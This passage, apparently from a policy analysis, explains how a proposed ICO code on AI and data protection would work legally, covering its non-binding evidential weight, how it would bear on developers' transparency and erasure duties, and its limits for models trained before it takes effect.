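The code would make the ICO's expectations easier to enforce but would not turn them into separate legal duties. Murray called such codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing law. Their legal effect comes from section 127 of the Data Protection Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018). Nobody can take a company to court merely for departing from a code, but a code is admissible as evidence. Courts and tribunals must take any relevant provision into account, and so must the ICO when it carries out its data protection functions. Arnold & Porter expects the AI code to have the same weight as the ICO's existing codes on children's data and data sharing.

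Suppose the code says that developers who train on scraped data should publish a description of their exclusion filters, as Apple has promised to do. If another developer published nothing, the ICO could order it to comply with the UK GDPR's transparency rules. On appeal, the tribunal would have to consider the code, and the developer would probably need to show that it had informed people just as well another way. At present the ICO would have to make the same case from the law's general wording and its own interpretation of it.

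The code would also apply to developers outside the supervision programme, which have made no promises. It would put some pressure on the ICO too, because complainants could ask a court to review the ICO's decision on how to handle their complaint if it had ignored a relevant provision. Critics who want the ICO to act more often could hold it to a published standard.

The code could also help developers. If it accepted output filters as a sufficient response to some erasure requests, a developer with a good filter could cite the code in its defence. Companies that expect the ICO to quote the code against them therefore have good reason to try to influence its wording through the consultation.

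The code can do only so much about models that already exist, because courts and the ICO have to consider a provision only for questions about a period when it was in force. If the code takes effect in 2027, it will not govern how a developer scraped data and trained a model in 2024, although it could apply to its continued use of the dataset or the model.

The ICO will still have to bring cases. Its code on children's data has applied in full since September 2021, but its largest fine over children's data, against Reddit, came more than four years later. Developers who read the AI code in 2027 will judge the risk of ignoring it partly by what has happened to xAI.
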